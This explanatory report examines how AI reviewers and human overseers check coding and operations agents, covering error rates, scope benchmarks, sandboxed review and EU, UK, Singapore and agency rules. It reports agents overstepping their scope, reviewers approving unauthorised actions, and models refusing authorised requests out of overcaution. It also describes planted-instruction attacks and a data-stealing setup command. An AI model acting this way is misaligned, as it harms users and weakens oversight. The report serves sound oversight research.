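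In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Agents can make the same mistake, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated instructions as permission.

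Two of OpenAI's figures depend on how the company counted. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses minor. The 96.1% figure counts a run as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it, which is easier than rejecting every bad action.

OpenAI also published what it calls an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, people would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

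The snapshot shows how much the reviewer reduces interruptions, but its miss rate is unknown because nobody established how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. For acceptable actions, OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That implies a false-block rate of 0.9% only if the users were right to approve every request.

Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions doesn't give a miss rate either, although unrequested harm was less common with automated review than with manual approval at every level of severity.

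Attacks by outsiders are a harder test. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic, and the reviewer missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

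Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with automated review, but only 0.09% succeeded without review, so the agents resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The benefit of review is easier to see in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may explain some of the difference. Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

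### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose the operations agent's reviewer has Anthropic's March error rates. It misses 17% of overreach and blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions. An average week then looks like this:

| | Overreach | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8.3 | 40 | 48.3 |
| Allowed | 1.7 | 9,950 | 9,951.7 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The reviewer stops about eight of the ten bad actions and about 40 good ones, so roughly one block in six is right. This happens because acceptable actions outnumber overreach by 999 to 1, and even a tiny share of them outweighs nearly all of the overreach. If *p* is the share of actions that are overreach, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

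*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

A reviewer that missed nothing would raise the share of blocks that are right only from 17% to 20%. Halving the false-block rate would raise it to 29%. If the agent overreached ten times as often, 68% of blocks would be right, even though the reviewer would be no better.

The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic uses two stages. The quick first pass alone misses only 6.6% of overreach but blocks 8.5% of acceptable actions. In the running example, it would stop about nine bad actions a week and 849 good ones. Adding the second stage lets through one more bad action a week and about 809 more good ones.

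A false block usually does little harm. Anthropic says it normally leads to one retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another way. It does more harm when there is no other way, as when a customer is waiting for a legitimate refund, or when people see the blocks and learn that five out of six are wrong.

False blocks become more common as a company adds rules. In Beno's main test, one model wrongly matched each rule only 2.5% of the time. But it checked every action against 23 rules, and it wrongly flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions under at least one of them.

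### When nobody has stated the rule

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. The agents worked through 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. For each task, the benchmark lists the targets that the agent may change, and an action is out of scope if it affects anything else.

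In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. According to the benchmark, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

The three reviewers let through 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorised ones. The second reviewer, Codex's, blocked a larger share of authorised actions (10%) than of out-of-scope ones (7%). The researchers could not show statistically that any product's reviewer told the two kinds apart.

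Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code still failed to block at least as many actions as before. In Claude Code, the number missed fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage of the review, and the software treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

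The researchers then found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. So they added one sentence to each request, such as one saying that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. The reviewers then judged the same recorded actions again.

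| Product | Miss rate, without → with the statement | False-block rate, without → with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from those above because the reviewers don't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's reviewer checked the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

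Both kinds of error fell, which making the models more or less cautious could not have achieved. In a further test of nine models under a common procedure, the miss rate was 58% without a scope statement, and showing the models the results of earlier tool calls did not help. With a scope statement, the miss rate fell to 9%, and adding the tool results cut it to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a job number, so a reviewer that knows the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs still has to find out whose job it is.

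In other misses, Codex's reviewer recognised the overreach but approved the action anyway. The reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. With scope statements, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible.

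The statements improved the agents' own behaviour even more. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Without them, the three products had ended 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively with a change that the benchmark forbids.

### Why these results differ so much from the companies'

The tests define bad actions differently. Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that somebody objected to or flagged, while OpenAI's invented cases involve leaking data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. A reviewer can often recognise such an action from the action itself, but restarting a colleague's service looks the same as restarting one's own.

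The two tests also used different kinds of acceptable actions. Anthropic calculated its 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, most of them presumably harmless. The benchmark's acceptable actions were deletions, cancellations and restarts, almost identical to the forbidden ones.

It is also debatable whether approving an action that breaks an unstated rule is the reviewer's mistake. The benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, and people often disagree about what such requests allow. The rates of 54% to 93% mostly measure the gap between what users write and what they mean. The rates of 8% to 26% measure the reviewers' performance better, but under favourable conditions, because Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key and did not test incomplete or mistaken ones.

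A company therefore needs to know which kind of overreach its agent commits. If the operations agent's ten bad actions a week break unwritten rules, a reviewer that misses 80% of them would stop two of them instead of eight. Even with a false-block rate of just 0.4%, only one in 21 of its blocks would be correct.

Reviewers can judge actions very accurately when they have both the rule and the facts. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 50 operations and wrote four sets of circumstances for each, two that made the operation lawful and two that did not. A refund, for instance, might be lawful while an employee holds a manager's delegation and unlawful after the manager withdraws it. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly, but one that looks only for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

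### Commands whose effects are hidden

Sometimes neither the request nor the command contains the fact a reviewer needs to judge an action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary command that cleans up a software project and rebuilds it. The clean-up step deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another, and a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

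The Caper system runs the agent's command before review, inside a container with no network access, and withholds the output from the agent. It then gives the reviewer a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command hid a harmful one. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these. On a second benchmark, built by others, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

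This would suit the operations agent's deletions, much like the isolated run in a staged approval. It wouldn't help with refunds or emails, because a container can't show how a payment service or supplier will respond.

### Predicting what the user would decide

Another kind of reviewer predicts what a particular user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether they would let an imagined assistant share their data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's other answers and those of similar people.

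The model's predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it acted only on the predictions it was most confident about, but it then decided only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

People had allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so a system that approved every request would be right 69% of the time. Without any history of a person's decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. With a few of the person's earlier answers, this rose to 77.7%, so most of its value comes from knowing the person's record. It was least accurate for people whose answers varied by subject, and was right only 49% of the time for one of them.

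The main objection is that the record of people's past decisions may be a bad guide. People who approve 97% of prompts may be expressing a preference, or they may have stopped reading. A system that perfectly imitated the testers in Anthropic's experiment would approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands. It would also look accurate, because accuracy is usually measured by agreement with the user.

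The participants in the data-sharing study were not tired in this way. The researchers had asked them about privacy at the start and warned them that the assistant might request things it didn't need. They still shared data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary. Predictions based on such answers would repeat the error. They may be good enough for preferences, such as whether to share a calendar, but are a poor basis for deciding whether an employee had the authority to grant a refund.

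### Whether a reviewer is enough without hard limits

Neither company says automated review is sufficient on its own. Anthropic warns in its documentation that automated review does not guarantee safety, and tells administrators to use deny rules for anything that must never happen. Trębacz and colleagues write that people misled OpenAI's reviewer in tests, and that they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They add that the reviewer would not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI combines the reviewer with a sandbox in its own use of Codex.

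The dispute is over how much to rely on the AI reviewer. Anthropic argues that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Strict limits can also backfire when they frustrate people. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that starts with "python". One user had given standing permission to launch a second agent with all its checks turned off.

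Simon Willison wants more independent evidence that automated review can withstand attacks. He imagines a software package whose instructions include a command to download some files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup but steals the user's data, and Willison doubts that this kind of reviewer could stop it. He would prefer to find ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

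*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes, from a test of the agents themselves, that the surrounding software should check authority and not leave it to the model. The test uses 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is authorised in one scenario and unauthorised in the other. Ten models got both scenarios right in 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about who had asked or what that person was entitled to do, and in 49% when they had that information.

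Hard limits can't make a model complete authorised requests. When the researchers in the same test assumed a perfect check that blocked every unauthorised action, the models still got only 63% of pairs right, because they refused or failed to complete many authorised requests. They often said the data was sensitive, even when the user had every right to it.

Whether a rule needs a reviewer depends largely on whether the company can express it in terms that software can check. Many of the unstated rules in the study by Yang and colleagues concerned who owned a file or which environment it was in. A credential that gives access only to Alex's files would enforce ownership however the agent phrased the command. Such limits cannot catch extra refunds that are valid payments but that nobody requested, so catching those requires a reviewer that reads the request.

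Whether AI review is enough also depends on the size of the loss. If the agent tried to delete the company's tax records once a month, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate would let it happen about twice a year. Removing delete permission from the agent's credential would block every attempt made with that credential.

### What people still have to do

Writing down the agent's scope may be the most valuable human task. Anthropic lets an administrator describe trusted systems and forbidden actions in ordinary sentences, and by default trusts little beyond the project the agent is working on. A few scope statements may be enough, since eight covered all 128 tasks in the study by Yang and colleagues. One for the operations agent might read: "Refund only the customers named in the request, once per late order, and not if they have already received compensation."

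Adding examples of both forbidden and acceptable actions to a rule helps a reviewing model apply it. Beno added such examples to one-sentence rules. A rule against permanent deletion, for instance, would include moving a file to the trash as an acceptable action. One model's detection of hazards rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models in the main comparison. However, AI models wrote and labelled the test cases, and Beno works for a company that makes approval software, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own cases.

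Administrators also have to check how their rules combine. In Claude Code, a developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's soft denials. An administrator who writes a new list of denials without the marker that keeps the default ones will delete all the defaults.

People also have to check the cases that the reviewer sends them. At three minutes each, checking all 48 weekly blocks would take about two and a half hours. The difficulty is staying alert when most of them are false alarms. In Yan's trial, where a model sent every overreach action to a person, people approved 46% of them. If the reviewer keeps blocking the same destination, Anthropic suggests adding it to the trusted systems so that people don't get repeated prompts. When someone overrides a block, the permission can be narrow. In Codex, it covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks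 it again.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. When Claude Code reaches its limit on blocked actions in such a run, the blocked action doesn't happen but the agent carries on. The process owner may then receive a finished report on a task the agent only partly completed.

Finally, someone has to audit the reviewer. Checking the actions it blocked reveals only those it was wrong to block, not the errors it missed. The 1.7 weekly misses are among 9,952 approved actions, so a random sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of including any. Planting errors works better, especially in pairs like those of Jing and colleagues. The company could submit the same refund twice, once with a valid delegation and once with an expired one. A useful reviewer would approve the first and block the second.

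The audit should separately record cases where the reviewer gave no usable answer. One small model in that study, asked for a detailed written judgement, failed to produce a valid answer in about three quarters of cases. The software blocked all of those actions, so a count of blocks would have made the model look strict. Adding a second reviewer can also do more harm than good. In a larger set of 1,215 requests, adding one removed the first reviewer's only wrong approval but led to the rejection of an additional 171 lawful requests.

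In five of six runs, changing the output format let some lawful requests through and blocked others that had previously succeeded. Totals can hide such changes, so the company should compare decisions case by case whenever it changes the reviewer's model, instructions or output format.

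## What laws and official guidance ask of a human overseer

How much human oversight the law requires depends mainly on what the agent decides and whom the decision affects. A company that checks 300 of its agent's actions a week and audits its automated reviewer may therefore be doing more than the law requires, or much less. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for some systems. Data protection law covers important decisions about individuals. Official guidance on agents also covers ordinary payments and deletions, but it is voluntary.

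### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the two ways a system can qualify. The first covers systems that are regulated products requiring an outside safety assessment, or safety components of such products. The second covers systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, evaluating workers, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness.

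The operations agent deletes old files, issues refunds and emails suppliers, and none of these purposes is on the list. The list would cover the agent if the company also used it to assign refund cases to employees based on their individual behaviour at work, or to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

Some systems with a listed purpose are exempt because they do only a narrow or preparatory job, such as putting CVs into a common format. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, points out that anyone relying on the exemption needs a documented assessment.

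Agents sold for general office work are harder to classify. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. It would still count as high-risk if the terms of service banned ranking job applicants but the advertising promoted that use. Read literally, the draft could apply the high-risk rules to a company even if it uses such a product only for refunds.

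A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the company bought its agent to handle refunds and then used it to rank job applicants, it could become responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it. Splitting the ranking among several agents probably wouldn't avoid the rules because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

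The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 and the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

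### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A duplicate refund costs the company money but poses none of these risks. Still, the article lists in some detail what an overseer should be able to do, and the operations agent is a useful test of that list.

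The overseer must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. In the refund task, one such limitation is that the agent searches only the main warehouse's delivery records. The overseer would not learn this from a general course on AI or from the agent's log. The clause requires monitoring but does not say that a person must inspect every action.

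Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a modest requirement. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, so a provider could display a prominent warning about it without improving anyone's decisions.

The requirement to interpret the output correctly fits a system that gives a person a score or recommendation to consider, but an agent's output is often an action. To interpret a proposed €90 refund, the employee needs to know the price, the delay and any earlier compensation. The article mentions interpretation tools, but these can also mislead, as the green ticks may have done in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

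The overseer must be free not to use the system, and able to disregard, override or reverse its output. With an agent, this power depends on timing. An employee can cancel a refund before the payment service executes it, but afterwards may have to ask the customer for the money back.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Suppose the employee notices the mistake in the refund task after 100 of the 212 payments. Stopping the agent prevents the other 112, but the state is safe only if the records show which customers the agent has already paid. Otherwise, whoever restarts the task may pay some of them twice. A stop button that reaches only the main agent could also leave its subordinate agents running.

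The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no limit on the share of mistakes overseers may miss, and it does not require anyone to test whether real overseers catch them. Elsewhere, the Act requires the provider to include in its technical documentation an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs.

Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, the oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. This seems to allow oversight by sampling, in stages or with automated checks, as long as people can still oversee the system effectively.

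### Whom the company must assign

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these terms, so each deployer has to work out what they mean for its own system.

One person may not have all the competence needed. An engineer can read the agent's code, while the head of refunds knows about the second warehouse. The article lets a company organise its own resources, so the two could divide the work.

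An overseer needs the authority to make the decision under review. An employee who may grant refunds of up to €100 lacks the authority to approve one of €180, however well they understand it. An employee also has little authority in practice if their manager reverses every refusal.

Support could reasonably include time. A competent, trained reviewer who needs three minutes per case but receives 25 cases an hour would still have to hurry. The article does not set a maximum workload.

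IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether they have the training or the power to refuse. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, providers supply the basic oversight tools and deployers supply the people.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

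### When human involvement is meaningful

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

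European data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". For the oversight to be meaningful, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the employee routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

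In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A company whose employees nearly always follow an agent's recommendations could face a similar argument. A high approval rate alone would not settle the matter, but the company would have a better defence if it could show that employees examined customers' records and changed the result when the records justified it.

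Under Article 22, reviewing a sample of decisions seems unlikely to count as human involvement in the rest. If an agent makes 1,000 significant decisions and a person examines 30, nobody has considered the other 970. Approving a standing rule in advance would probably not be enough either, because the approver has not seen the data of the person affected. An automated reviewer only adds more automated processing. The company can use samples and automated review to improve quality, but any significant decision that no person considers must fall under one of the article's exceptions.

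The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

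The UK law is also more permissive than the GDPR. Companies can generally automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive information, such as health data.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, written before the new Act, that human reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They must weigh up the recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. An employee who sees only the words "claim rejected" and an approval button cannot weigh up the recommendation in this way.

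The French data protection authority has also published a note on AI agents, following commentary from its British and Spanish counterparts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The current version dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. It accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale and recommends human approval at significant points instead.

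These points include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. The framework's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments, which make up most of the operations agent's work. But the framework also describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A company could therefore cite it to support requiring human approval for every refund, or only for those above €100.

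IMDA says approval prompts should be short and make the risk clear, without overwhelming the approver with raw logs. Approvers may need to edit a plan rather than accept or reject it, and companies can require a written reason for high-risk decisions. The framework gives the example of a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. This helps people who can't read the commands, but a mistaken explanation could persuade them to approve something harmful.

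IMDA also recommends regular audits of the human overseers. A company can track how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Overseers who respond very quickly or rarely intervene may be approving actions without checking them, but these measures do not show whether anyone caught a mistake.

The framework includes sampling. One of its cases is Dayos, a software company whose agent handles requests to the company's own IT department. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether human review was realistic.

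| Share of requests | Examples | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The person who made the request confirms the solution; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work without the agent |

Even this scheme requires judgement, because granting an access request can amount to changing someone's permissions. The framework also gives no figures for how many requests the reviewer checks or how many mistakes the checks find.

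Payroll at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, is a closer parallel to the refund task. An agent runs the payroll, and before each monthly run the human resources director approves a credential that defines which records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. A similar cap on total refunds would help. When the operations agent pays 212 customers just under €100 each, no single payment reaches the limit for human approval, but the total is almost €21,200.

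### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies and NIST

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is more cautious than Singapore's framework. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

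The agencies want prior human approval for high-impact actions, and human review or approval wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, such as when an agent deletes critical records. They also want a person to review requests to delete logs before the deletion goes ahead. Under the guidance, several agents can approve a moderate-stakes action, but a high-stakes action needs both agreement among agents and approval by a person. A company can therefore replace some human approvals with automated review, but it has to decide which actions count as moderate or high stakes. The agencies suggest classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

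System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person's approval is necessary. It is less clear whether they may leave that decision to a separate AI reviewer. For high-impact actions, an ask rule fits the guidance better than an AI reviewer, because it always sends the action to a person.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why approving individual payments isn't enough. In it, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent. The system checked the agent's permissions only at the start, and the attacker uses them to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. A person who checked each refund might stop some bad payments, but would not stop the attacker from reaching those agents. The guidance recommends rechecking authorisation for every request and keeping agents with different functions separate.

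In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what each may do. Such controls could help prove that the head of refunds approved a particular €180 payment, but would not show that the head of refunds understood it.

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls on organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes and the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems, but it does not prescribe a test or a passing score.

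### Formal standards

A European standard could eventually make Article 14 more specific. Harmonised standards are those that Europe's standards bodies have prepared at the Commission's request and the EU has published in its Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to one, the Act presumes that it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate.

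The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were then still in development, according to the European Parliament. Companies preparing for December 2027 therefore do not yet have the planned standard on human oversight, which also covers logging and transparency.

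The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Companies can obtain certification against it, but a certificate does not by itself create a presumption that a system complies with Article 14. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers how to keep automated AI systems controllable, including how control passes between a system and a person. ISO and IEC have also been drafting guidance specifically on human oversight, numbered 42105.

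### How the requirements compare

| Source | What the person must understand | Powers the person needs | Whether effectiveness must be shown | Whether samples or automated review can replace approval of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's relevant capacities and limits, and its output | Override, reverse and stop | Providers must design for effective oversight, but Articles 14 and 26 set no detection rate | Probably, if oversight remains effective, but not for remote biometric identification |
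| GDPR | The data relevant to the individual decision | Change the decision | Companies must be able to demonstrate compliance, but there is no set test | Not if the company relies on human involvement to avoid Article 22 |
| UK data protection law | The recommendation, the data behind it and other relevant factors | Go against the recommendation | As under the GDPR | Not as human involvement, but the law allows more automated decisions, with safeguards |
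| IMDA | The agent's common failures and the subject of the decision | Approve, reject, edit or take over | Recommends regular audits of overseers | Yes, for low-risk, reversible actions |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Little detail beyond general AI literacy | Approve, monitor, interrupt and reverse | Recommends testing whether agents can bypass human checks | Automated approval for moderate stakes, human approval for high stakes |
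| NIST's risk framework | Enough to operate the system proficiently | The organisation defines them | Recommends assessing and documenting oversight | The organisation decides |

The main distinction is between overseeing a system and taking part in a decision. A company can oversee a system by monitoring it, sampling its work and stopping it when necessary. But to show that a person took part in a decision, it needs evidence that they considered that case.

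### Applying the rules to a refund

Suppose a customer asks for €180 because an order arrived late, and the operations agent proposes to pay. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not normally apply, even after December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to matter either, because the customer gets what they asked for. The company still has its own reasons to check it, and the guidance for agents supports human approval if the company treats the payment as high-impact.

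The approver should be someone with the authority to approve €180. IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the employee's own limit is €100, the software should send the request to the head of refunds, along with the order, the delivery date and any earlier compensation.

If the agent rejects the request, the decision matters more under data protection law, because the customer may lose money they were entitled to. It is uncertain whether losing €180 is significant enough for Article 22, and the answer may depend on the customer's circumstances. If the contract or consumer law entitled the customer to the money, they could also argue that the refusal had a legal effect.

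A permission policy can easily leave out such refusals. An ask rule for refunds above €100 never produces a prompt for them, because the agent makes no payment. A company that wants meaningful human involvement has to send proposed refusals to a person as well. That person needs the delivery records from both warehouses and the power to grant the refund. If the company prefers to automate significant refusals, it needs a legal basis and a way for customers to reach a person who can reconsider the decision.

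## Tests of whether an approver understands enough

Laws and official guidance require overseers to be competent but don't explain how to tell whether someone is. Scholars have proposed several criteria, and applying them to one approver shows how they differ. Suppose the head of refunds personally decides each refund over €100 and has approved a standing rule that lets the operations agent pay the rest without asking.

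### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if they know about that action, can carry it out and want to. They therefore consider an overseer effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

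| Condition | What the overseer needs | The head of refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Can refuse a €180 refund, but sees an €80 one only after the agent has paid it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | Knows about the second warehouse, but not that the agent never searches its records |
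| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through | Decides refunds between meetings, often when tired |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk while giving other interests suitable weight | Has a bonus that depends on clearing refunds quickly |

An approver's power to influence the system has to be real. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to give a person that power. Refusing a €180 refund is a pseudo-option for the head of refunds if the agent then pays the same customer €90 twice, which the standing rule allows.

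An approver doesn't need perfect knowledge. The head of refunds needs to know which records the agent reads, but not how a language model works. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. The agent overlooked some late orders because its input came from only one warehouse.

Self-control in this sense depends on the job as well as the person. An overseer lacks self-control if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy for overseers, but accepts that good design can't rule out bad intentions. Some measures can also backfire. An overseer who has to file a report after every refusal may approve doubtful cases to avoid justifying a refusal.

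The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. If the head of refunds couldn't have known that the agent ignored earlier compensation, they were not morally responsible for preventing the 30 duplicate payments in the March refund task. Legal responsibility may be different.

These conditions help a company choose a remedy. For example, training can improve what the head of refunds knows, but it can't give them power over a payment that has already gone out. But all four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough for a particular job.

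### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider the whole system of people and machines. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more widely. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so its behaviour would change if those reasons did. One example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. Showing it a husky in the snow exposes the fault.

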